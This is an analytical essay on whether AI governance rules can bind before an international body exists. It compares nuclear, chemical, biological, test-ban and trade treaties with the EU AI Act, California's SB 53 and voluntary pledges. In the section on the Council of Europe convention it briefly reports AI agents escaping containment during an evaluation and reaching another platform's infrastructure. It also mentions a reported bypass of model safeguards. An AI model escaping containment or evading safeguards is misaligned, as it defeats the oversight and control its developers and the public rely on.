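The ten votes achieved little because the Soviet Union could block anything in the Security Council. A 1972 study for a US House committee, available on govinfo, describes what happened next. The Council sent the report back in March 1947. The Soviet Union proposed twelve amendments, and members argued over whether to have one treaty or several and, if several, which should come first. The Soviet Union vetoed the majority's plan in the summer of 1948. That autumn it offered to bring a prohibition treaty and a control treaty into operation at the same time, but the two sides got no closer. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly suspended the talks in November.

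The 1948 offer is a reason to doubt that the plan failed because of the order. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials were also unenthusiastic about the plan. They expected their monopoly to last, in some cases for decades, and they wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet army they couldn't match in Europe. Quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet spies, did further damage.

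Historians disagree about how much some of these causes mattered, especially espionage, and about Baruch himself. One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite suspects that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. Others blame confusion, because Truman chose Baruch to please Congress and soon regretted it, and Baruch then praised the ban on vetoes so loudly that he could not trade it away. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved international control, which would have required a change as large as Stalin dying in 1945 or far less rivalry in Europe and Asia. They admit that their evidence is much richer on Washington than on Moscow, but Holloway's documents from Stalin's papers point to the same conclusion.

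The 1946 negotiations give little support to the claim that either the rule or the body must come first. The rivals' dispute over the order was largely about which side would be exposed while the institution was being built.

### Six later treaties

The six treaties in the table were chosen because they differ in whether the rule or the body came first, so counting successes among them would prove nothing about treaties in general. States concluded all six, so the table also leaves out cases like the Baruch Plan, where a dispute over the order ended without a treaty.

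| Treaty | Rule agreed | Rule in force | Body working | Conduct in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | March 1970 | Inspecting agency since 1957; first inspection agreement under the treaty in February 1972 | Most members complied; North Korea later went six years without the inspections it owed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | April 1972 | March 1975 | No verifying body; a small support unit since 2007 | The United States had already given up its weapons; the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
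| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | Preparatory commission from 1993; full organisation from April 1997 | States prepared, and could still lawfully keep their stocks |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | Not in force | Preparatory commission since November 1996; monitoring network running | No signatory has openly tested since signing; three states that never signed have |
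| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade | October 1947 | Only provisionally, from January 1948 | Planned organisation never opened; World Trade Organization from January 1995 | Members cut tariffs in eight rounds, with many exceptions |
| High seas biodiversity agreement | June 2023 | 17 January 2026 | Conference of the parties had a year to hold its first meeting; a UN office fills in | Too early to judge |

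### When an inspector was ready

Eleven years after Baruch's speech, states created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a forum essay, fairly describes the agency as much weaker than the authority he had wanted. The agency owned no uranium mines and ran no power stations, but it did have inspectors, so the drafters of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty could assign inspections to a body that already worked.

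Even so, the rule took effect before the inspections did. From March 1970, article II of the treaty prohibited member states without nuclear weapons from making or acquiring them. Article III also required each of these states to negotiate its own inspection agreement with the agency, on a timetable of about two years. The first agreement, Finland's, took effect in February 1972, so article II was binding for nearly two years before any inspections were required under the treaty.

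The gap was much longer for North Korea, which joined in December 1985 and should have had an agreement in force by the middle of 1987, but didn't until April 1992. In the meantime it ran a reactor at Yongbyon that could produce plutonium for weapons. Within months of arriving, inspectors found that its declarations didn't match their samples. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The missing agreement had delayed discovery, but the ban still applied, and North Korea was already in breach of article III by not concluding the agreement.

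Iraq shows that a fully operational institution can still miss violations if its members give it too narrow a mandate. Iraq had an inspection agreement with the IAEA from 1972, and inspectors visited regularly. But it built its secret weapons programme at sites it had not declared, where the inspectors did not go, and the outside world learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

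States accept this much intrusion only when they are frightened. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, says states accepted IAEA inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger, and calls that degree of voluntary international control unprecedented.

The Chemical Weapons Convention came closest to starting its rules and its institution at the same time, because its drafters delayed its entry into force to allow time for preparation. Under Article XXI, the convention would take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. In the meantime, a preparatory commission in The Hague wrote manuals, bought equipment and trained inspectors. Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, the convention took effect on 29 April 1997, and inspections began that June.

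This orderly start meant that for four years the convention did not oblige the United States or Russia to give up their stocks of tens of thousands of tonnes. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned the use of chemical weapons in war, so the interval was less dangerous than it would have been with an entirely new rule. The protocol did not protect against private groups, but a government does not have to wait for a treaty to take effect before binding people at home. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo underground. Japan had signed the convention but not ratified it, and within weeks its parliament banned the production and possession of chemical weapons, two years before the convention took effect.

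Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, and agreed to apply it provisionally for the month before formally becoming a party. Because the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already existed, its inspectors could reach Damascus on 1 October, thirteen days before the convention entered into force for Syria. But Syria broke the convention even after it was in force and the organisation was working. A joint investigation by the organisation and the UN blamed the Syrian government for another sarin attack, at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

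### When nobody was ready

The Biological Weapons Convention set rules with almost no institution to enforce them. Its parties may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and they had nine months from its entry into force to destroy or convert their existing stocks. The treaty has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can consult it under article V or complain to the Security Council under article VI, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

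The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, and destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the convention's official documents, but within two years of signing it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that worked on weapons. It kept expanding the network after the convention took effect, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Western officials learned the scale of the programme from a defector in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

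The Soviet government's behaviour suggests that a rule can bind states without an institution to enforce it. The government never claimed that the convention was ineffective because it had no inspectors. It hid the programme and falsely blamed the anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat, as a government would if it knew the rule applied to it. In the terms used here, the convention was binding and applicable from March 1975, and the Soviet Union did not obey it.

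It is uncertain whether inspectors would have caught the Soviet Union, because a fermenter can make vaccine one month and anthrax the next, and a weapons institute can look much like a pharmaceutical one. Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Since 2007 the convention has had an Implementation Support Unit with a handful of staff. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies and the models behind them, cites the unit as an example of a secretariat with a limited mandate.

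In trade, by contrast, the rules took effect but the planned institution never opened. In October 1947, 23 governments signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade as a stopgap until an International Trade Organization opened, and eight of them began applying it provisionally on 1 January 1948. The US Congress would not approve the organisation's charter, and in December 1950 the Truman administration stopped seeking approval. The agreement lasted 47 years, and its secretariat was officially the interim commission for the failed organisation.

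Because the agreement applied only provisionally, any government could leave at sixty days' notice, and members had to apply a large part of it only as far as their existing laws allowed. The United States could therefore, for decades, put extra duties on subsidised imports without first showing, as the agreement required, that they injured an American industry. The agreement still worked rather well, because members could police it themselves. An exporter who meets an illegal tariff knows about it the same day and complains to its own government. Members authorised retaliation only once in the agreement's history, in 1952, when they let the Netherlands limit imports of American flour in response to American restrictions on dairy products. The Dutch barely used this permission, so fear of formal sanctions can't explain much of the compliance. Governments wanted access to one another's markets,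 and each knew that the others could withdraw it.

### A working body without a rule in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty reverses the usual order by putting the institution before the rule. Article IV requires the monitoring system to be capable of verifying compliance by the time the treaty enters into force, so a preparatory commission in Vienna has been building the system since November 1996. About 300 of the planned 337 stations and laboratories now monitor for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, or for radioactive particles.

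The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force. Article XIV requires ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Nearly 180 other states have ratified, but any one of the nine can keep the ban from taking effect.

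Yet nuclear testing has almost stopped. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the three had signed the test-ban treaty, so none broke even the limited duty that comes with signing. As of early 2026, no government had announced a test since North Korea's in September 2017. The monitoring network detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, when the network was only partly built.

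The restraint on nuclear testing looked less secure in 2026 than it had for a long time. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered American testing to resume on an equal basis with other countries, though his energy secretary said days later that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret explosive test in June 2020. China denied it, and the head of the test ban organisation said its monitoring network had recorded nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time. Some explosions are too small for the network to detect reliably. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to resolve such doubts, but no state can request one until the treaty is in force.

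The network made secret tests harder, but it doesn't account for all of this restraint. The states best able to test in secret also had less reason to. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had all carried out dozens of tests or more before 1996 and could learn much of what they still needed from computer models and laboratory experiments. They would have learned less from a new test than their rivals would have learned from observing it.

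### A deliberate mixture on the high seas

The newest of the six, the agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, has been in force since 17 January 2026 and lists the common heritage of humankind among its principles. Some of its rules already apply to the parties. No state may claim sovereignty over marine genetic resources (the useful genetic material of ocean life) on the high seas. Parties must also assess the environmental impact of planned activities there, and this duty applies already because each government carries out the assessment itself. Other commitments depend on an institution that the parties are still setting up. Creating a protected area requires a decision by the conference of the parties, and the full system for sharing money from genetic resources needs decisions and a fund.

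This is close to the split position, except that one positive duty, impact assessment, did not have to wait for the institution. It takes a good deal of administration, but national ministries can do that. Only choices that the parties must make together have to wait.

### When did states comply?

None of the treaties that have taken effect makes its central prohibition depend on whether the body is working. Where drafters wanted the institution ready first, they delayed the treaty's start date, as they did with the chemical weapons and test ban treaties. Rules can therefore bind without a body, as those in the biological weapons and trade agreements did for decades.

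The presence of a body predicts compliance poorly. Iraq and Syria cheated even though inspectors were available, while members of the trade agreement mostly kept their tariff promises with a borrowed secretariat. The visibility of a breach seems to explain more. Tariffs are public, and seismometers on other continents can detect a sizable nuclear explosion. But outsiders can't see a fermenter inside a closed laboratory, and the largest known violation in the table took place in such laboratories.

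Visibility can't be the whole explanation, because the treaty had no inspectors and the United States had the same opportunity as the Soviet Union to hide a biological weapons programme. The United States had concluded by 1969 that it gained little from these weapons when it already had nuclear ones, so it had nothing it wished to hide. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but wanted biological ones as well, and it built an industry to make them under the same treaty.

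## What binds frontier AI developers today without an international body?

Frontier developers already have legal duties, and hardly any depend on an international institution. Most come from the European Union and a few American states. International law may also oblige governments to regulate AI, but lawyers dispute this, and the first treaty on AI is not yet in force.

### Do states already have a duty to regulate AI?

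Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that they do. The three law professors accept that nobody can say how likely AI is to cause human extinction. They build the duty from existing law in roughly five steps:

1. Under the *precautionary principle*, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The best-known wording comes from the Rio Declaration on the environment of 1992.
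2. The principle now reaches beyond the environment. States have written it into treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and trade law lets them take provisional health measures while the evidence is incomplete.
3. Advanced AI fits the principle, because many experts take the threat seriously while others doubt that it exists, and proof might come too late.
4. Precaution requires governments to act, and does more than permit it. The authors lean here on the seabed chamber's 2011 opinion about sponsoring states, which extended due diligence to cases with insufficient evidence but "plausible indications of potential risks".
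5. The right to life tells governments what to do. They must assess the danger and pass laws that deter it, whether a public agency or a private company creates it.

The fifth step matters most in practice, because human rights bodies already hear complaints, while a court with jurisdiction over precaution and AI would be hard to find. The UN's Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, says that states must guard against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. On this argument, a government that hosts a frontier developer has a duty to protect people abroad as well as at home.

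Druzin and colleagues cite most of the legal authorities against their position, often in footnotes. The seabed chamber saw only a trend towards making precaution customary law. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as custom, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks it covers only the environment under general international law. The seabed chamber was also interpreting the duties of states that had joined a treaty and chosen to sponsor a miner, and no comparable treaty on AI is in force.

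The precautionary principle may also only justify regulation, not require it, which is how James Crawford's textbook on international law presents it. That would still help a government that restricts a foreign AI model. It can expect a complaint under trade law, and the WTO's appeal judges have accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. But the principle would not oblige anyone else to follow. A more demanding version, which would make developers prove a model safe before releasing it, has the least support. Druzin and colleagues find it logical but concede that too few states accept it, and the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay.

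The right to life has a firmer legal basis, but the cases fit AI poorly. The European Court's examples include a rubbish tip and a reservoir near people's homes, where engineers understood how the harm would happen. Experts disagree about whether AI poses a danger of extinction at all. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, a 2022 decision in which the Human Rights Committee considered sea-level rise ten to fifteen years ahead. The Committee found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government that says it is still studying AI could use the same reasoning.

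China has signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that people could not rely on its main articles directly in American courts. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life binds every state anyway because it is also customary law. That argument covers China, but it doesn't give anyone a court in which to sue either government.

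It therefore seems plausible that states have a duty to investigate serious AI risks and to have some law for dealing with them. A duty to cap training compute or license developers does not seem plausible, because human rights bodies give states considerable choice in how they meet their duties, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* leaves the form of regulation to later work. The duty to investigate and legislate may be binding, but it is hard to apply and falls only on governments. Under the UN's principles on business and human rights, companies should respect those rights, but the principles create no legal obligation.

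### A treaty waiting for ratifications

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its framework convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories as of late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified the convention by then, on 15 May 2026.

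The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the Council's member states (Stoyanova, 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU is not a member state, so it cannot count toward those three, all of which are still missing. Until the convention is in force, signatories are only obliged not to defeat its object and purpose.

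Once in force, the convention will bind states, which must apply it to their own public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private developers, article 3 requires each state to "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the official explanatory report, these may include voluntary measures. A government could therefore try to meet its obligation by relying on company promises that are not legally binding.

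Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that the first, from June 2022, covered AI activities by both public and private actors. The July 2023 draft dropped that wording, along with the terms "AI provider" and "AI user". The negotiating record is confidential, so outsiders can't tell which governments asked for the change, but civil society groups complained that American involvement had weakened the text. Stoyanova doesn't think general wording necessarily makes the duties weak, because states have to read them together with human rights law, which already requires governments to protect people from harm by private parties.

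Each state must declare how it will deal with private companies by the time it ratifies the convention. By October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed declarations from three parties. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely mainly on its existing AI Act. Developers that sell in Europe would therefore notice little difference when the convention took effect.

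The exemptions matter more for frontier AI. The convention doesn't cover national defence, states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it leaves out most research on systems not yet available for use. Some of the most worrying incidents have happened at that research stage. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research exemption doesn't cover tests that could interfere with human rights, and a state could argue that a break-in like this was such a test. A large training run that touched nobody else's computers would probably still be exempt.

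The treaty's duties apply even if its conference of the parties is not yet working. The conference has twelve months after entry into force to adopt its rules of procedure, and each state must report to it within two years of joining. Meanwhile, every party must set up or designate its own independent oversight body. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it has no power over developers.

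### The EU's year of duties without fines

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 directly binds any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Every provider must document its models, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data, with some relief for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

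These duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2027. But the Commission could not demand documents, test models itself, order a withdrawal or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Fines can now reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a year, the rules were binding and the Commission's AI Office had staff to answer questions about them, but it could not punish a developer for ignoring them. That year offers a rare chance to see how frontier developers behave under a legal duty before anyone can enforce it.

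The rules themselves were barely ready. The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which was due by 2 May 2025. Independent experts finished it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. While the code was late, executives of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French developer Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be none, and the duties for general-purpose models were not paused.

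Signing the code is voluntary. It gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply, and those that refuse must show the Commission by other means that they meet the same duties. About two dozen companies had signed when the duties began, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest, particularly on copyright. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

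Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. He did not argue that the Act had no force until the Commission could impose fines, and Meta's refusal did not release it from any of its duties under the Act.

The signatures are only modest evidence of compliance. Under the code, developers send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and much of that material stays confidential, so outsiders can't easily check whether a company did what it promised. Several signatories already had safety policies and may have changed little. Signatories also knew when fines would start, and the Commission had told them it would work with them informally during the first year. That year therefore suggests that large companies will prepare for a duty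 when they can see enforcement coming, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a treaty whose inspectorate has no opening date.

Whether or not states have a duty to regulate AI, those who wanted governments to act on catastrophic risk got at least part of what they asked for without a new treaty. Druzin and colleagues complained that the AI Act did not directly address the risk of human extinction. The code's safety chapter, published later, requires signatories to assess the risk that humans lose control of a model, and the risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

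The powers that began in August 2026 may take some time to lead to a fine. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, duties for the largest online platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission issued its first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025. At that pace, the first fine for a general-purpose model would come towards the end of 2028.

### Why Brussels postponed the other half

The AI Act sets separate duties for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or helps the police. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. They fall mostly on companies that build or use particular applications, but they also cover a frontier developer that sells such an application.

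The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, did not finish their technical standards by 2025 as planned. Many governments also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the national authorities that would enforce the rules. In November 2025, four months after its spokesman had ruled out a pause, the Commission proposed one in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It cited both delays and argued that companies would otherwise face needless costs.

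The European Commission's proposal came close to making the rules wait for a working governance body. The duties for high-risk AI would start only after the Commission had decided that standards or other guidance were available. Companies would then have six months to comply, or twelve for AI inside regulated products. Even without that decision, the duties would start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

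The European Parliament and the governments in the Council wanted legal certainty, so they rejected the trigger and turned the two backstops into fixed dates. Under the Commission's version, a company could not have known whether it had six months or two years left, and its competitors might have lobbied against a finding of readiness. Fixed dates also keep the Commission from deciding alone when a law passed by others takes effect. The *National Law Review* reported that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

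The missing standards did not obviously make compliance impossible, because the requirements are in the Act itself. A standard gives a company a recognised way of meeting them, and the Commission may issue its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to produce one. For most of the uses on the high-risk list, companies assess their own systems. A smaller group of uses requires a certificate from an approved outside body, and a company could not lawfully sell those systems if no such body existed. For the rest, the delay mainly spared companies cost and uncertainty.

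Readiness was the stated reason for the delay and probably a real one, but the Commission also presented the Omnibus as a way to cut the burden of regulation on business, and critics called it deregulation. If readiness had been its only concern, the Commission could have issued temporary specifications, much as it had used a code of practice to fill the gap for general-purpose models.

A practical explanation for treating the two differently is that a stopgap is easier to run for general-purpose models. A few dozen companies make the most capable ones, and they answer to one regulator in Brussels, while the high-risk rules cover thousands of companies under 27 sets of national authorities. Nothing in the Act makes the duties on general-purpose models less demanding, and the legislators did not change the dates for those duties.

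### American states start without a new agency

In the United States, the main binding duties on frontier developers come from state law. On 29 September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely before they started training it, and to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. On 29 September 2025, he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

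| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Extra condition for the main duties | None | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
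| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |

None of the three laws limits how much compute a training run can use, so the company from the opening example, which used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would not break any of them merely by finishing its run. It would have to write documents, assess risks and report incidents, though the main American duties would apply only if its revenue were high enough.

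SB 53 mostly requires developers to follow their own safety policies. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and it may not make materially false statements about its risks or about how well it follows the framework. The law sets few requirements for how strict the framework should be, so a company with a weak framework may find the law easier to obey than one with a demanding framework. Still, developers could once abandon their safety policies quietly, and they can now be fined for ignoring a policy while it is in force.

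California binds frontier AI developers through existing state offices. Developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which already handled earthquakes and wildfires, and the attorney general brings cases. The emergency office had to set up a way to receive the reports, but it doesn't license models or approve frameworks. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade similarly relied on a borrowed secretariat for decades. New York is creating a dedicated office inside its Department of Financial Services, but developers won't need that office's approval to release a model.

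Illinois has set an audit requirement that starts in 2028. An audit depends more on other people than publishing a framework does, because it needs qualified auditors who have agreed what to check. A fixed date that leaves time to prepare therefore makes sense, though the EU's experience with standards suggests that the preparation may take longer than legislators expect.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers have to follow these laws unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. The federal government has relied more on cooperation. In a comparison reported by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University describes the process under Executive Order 14409 as voluntary and contrasts it with the binding duties in California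 and the EU.

### When Washington ordered two models closed to foreigners

In June 2026, a U.S. government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had found a way around their safeguards. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

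The directive was a use rule, the simplest kind of model access rule. It bound one named company immediately, without a treaty or an international body. The company obeyed, which anyone could confirm by trying to open either model. This is about as good an example as an advocate of the rule-first position could want.

It also shows that a developer may need certain tools to comply with a prohibition. Here the developer had no way to verify identity, so it could not tell which customers to refuse, and a rule aimed at some users became a shutdown for all of them. The existence of an international agency would not by itself have solved this. A treaty that let some countries use a model and barred others would have the same problem, and so might a rule that reserved dangerous capabilities for approved security researchers.

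Users abroad lost access because of a decision by a government they could not vote out, and Biometric Update notes that the episode left questions about the evidence for the restriction and how anyone could have it reviewed. An international body might have offered a hearing or asked for the evidence, but it would probably have taken longer than 18 days. Speed matters a great deal if the safeguard failure is serious but much less if the report turns out to be wrong, so the case doesn't settle whether a single government should hold this power.

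### Pledges that bind nobody in law

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump said he would name somebody to oversee it. He called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court, and a company that abandoned it would owe no fine under it.

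A public promise can still have legal effects through other laws. American consumer protection law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has long used it against companies that broke their own published privacy policies. A developer that advertised outside audits and then skipped them might face a similar case. If the developer also wrote the promise into its framework under SB 53, California could fine it for breaking the promise. In both cases the obligation would come from existing law, and the accord would at most serve as evidence.

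The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026, led by France, has a wider group of signatories. Global News lists Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain among the governments that endorsed it, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere. The signatories agreed on a common framework for managing risk, on the responsibility of everyone involved in AI, and on sharing information about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI systems. They also said governments should develop laws that give companies certainty and protect citizens if AI causes large-scale damage.

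Some of the developers' commitments are fairly concrete. According to Libnanews (2026), which cites the French presidency's announcement, developers are to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, and evaluations are to cover malicious use and loss of control. Results that aren't sensitive will go into a public repository in a standard format so that people can compare models. That would address a weakness in the EU's code, under which outsiders see little of what developers tell the regulator. But the announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

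Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to anything in the declaration, but that it has no means of enforcement and no people to follow it up. He said that voluntary standards had not worked before. He wants regulators, which Canada or any other signatory could set up under its own law. Until they do, a company that stops sending its results to the repository breaks only a voluntary commitment.

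## Which rules on compute and model access need an international body?

Governments could start most of the rules proposed for an AI treaty with an existing office or a small new one, as California and the European Union did with their own rules. An international body matters most where several states must make a decision together, such as when to pause, how far to lower a cap or who gets access to a model. For the other rules, its main use would be to let rival states check on one another, and the tools for that were only partly ready in late 2026.

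### How far does the seabed comparison hold?

The international seabed (the Area) lies outside every state, so before the International Seabed Authority existed, a government could license or forbid mining there only by its own companies. Data centres are inside states, so a government can stop a training run in its territory without a treaty, by ordering the building's owner to stop it or by having the power cut. An unfinished AI agency would therefore leave a much smaller gap than the unfinished seabed regime did.

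Miners also had a reason to want an authority, because they needed exclusive rights that other states and lenders would recognise. AI developers don't need such rights, because they own their models under ordinary national law and a rival can train a similar model without depriving them of theirs. An AI agency would therefore have little to offer companies in return for their cooperation.

Developers need chips and customers from abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, that TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips, and that only three companies make the fast memory they use. The governments that host these companies could supply only states that accept a cap, much as the EU makes its rules a condition of selling in Europe. An agency would have this leverage only if those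 governments agreed to restrict supplies on its behalf.

The biggest difference between mining and AI is speed. The Authority could be late without much harm because there was no commercial mining to regulate. In AI, a company with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. This assumes each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The company would need about half of one per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that the research group Epoch AI has counted worldwide.

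The chemical weapons organisation took four years to prepare. In that time, the same chips could finish about fifty such runs, one after another. Companies spend months on experiments and testing between large runs, but even one that trained a new model every six months would have trained eight before the organisation opened.

Speed is also a standard objection to an "IAEA for AI". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists it alongside the large role of private companies and the lack of any shared alarm like the one that followed Hiroshima. A post on the Völkerrechtsblog argues that national rules and company promises leave a gap that no single state can close. The two views are compatible, because if institutions are slow, there is good reason to start some rules without them, but the institutions could still be useful once they arrive.

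### Has anyone proposed AI as common heritage?

Few people have proposed treating AI as a common heritage of mankind in a form that would affect frontier developers. Wye and Su (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as A Common Heritage of Mankind*, explore the idea for basic AI components, which they would free from intellectual property rights so that more people could experiment with them. Because their proposal would widen access to the technology, it offers little help to anyone who wants to limit large training runs.

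*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses "commons" as the political economist Elinor Ostrom did, to mean a resource that a defined group, such as a data cooperative, manages under its own rules. Such a group can exclude non-members, whereas the common heritage of mankind is supposed to benefit everyone.

AI seems to have no equivalent of the 1970 seabed Declaration, so a state that claimed the principle already covers frontier models would have almost nothing to cite. But AI rules, like seabed rules, can be divided into those a company can follow alone and those that require it to wait for a decision.

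### Who has to decide before a developer can comply?

| Rule | Who must decide something first? | Can a national regulator do it? | What a common body could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Nobody, once the text says how to count | Yes | Checks that rival states trust, and one new figure for everyone |
| Reporting of large runs | An office that will take the reports | Yes | Comparison of reports from different countries |
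| Licence to train | A licensing office, for every run | Yes, unless the treaty reserves the decision | One standard for all applicants |
| Pause on demand | Whoever may start and end the pause | Only for companies within its reach | A pause that begins everywhere at once |
| Inspection of models | An inspector, who chooses the tests | Yes | Results that other governments believe |
| Limits on dangerous access | Whoever defines the dangerous abilities and the permitted users | Yes, for developers within its reach | A single list across countries |
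| Shared access for other states | Whoever sets the shares, the terms and the price | Only as a gift or a bilateral deal | An allocation in which recipients have a vote |

A developer can obey a training cap without asking anyone, because it can estimate a run's size in advance. A national regulator can punish a company that exceeds the cap, but it may not see the company's work abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) repeats a calculation that training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, could have been disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. If a company spread such jobs over several countries, each regulator would find only small, lawful ones. Regulators might notice the pattern if they exchanged records, which they could start doing before any international agency opened.

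Reporting needs only a recipient and a form, as the EU's rule shows. But Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. An international office would receive the same unchecked figures. It could compare reports across borders, though a looser arrangement might do that too. Ansari mentions one model that wouldn't require a formal treaty, the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments agree on standards against money laundering and review one another's compliance.

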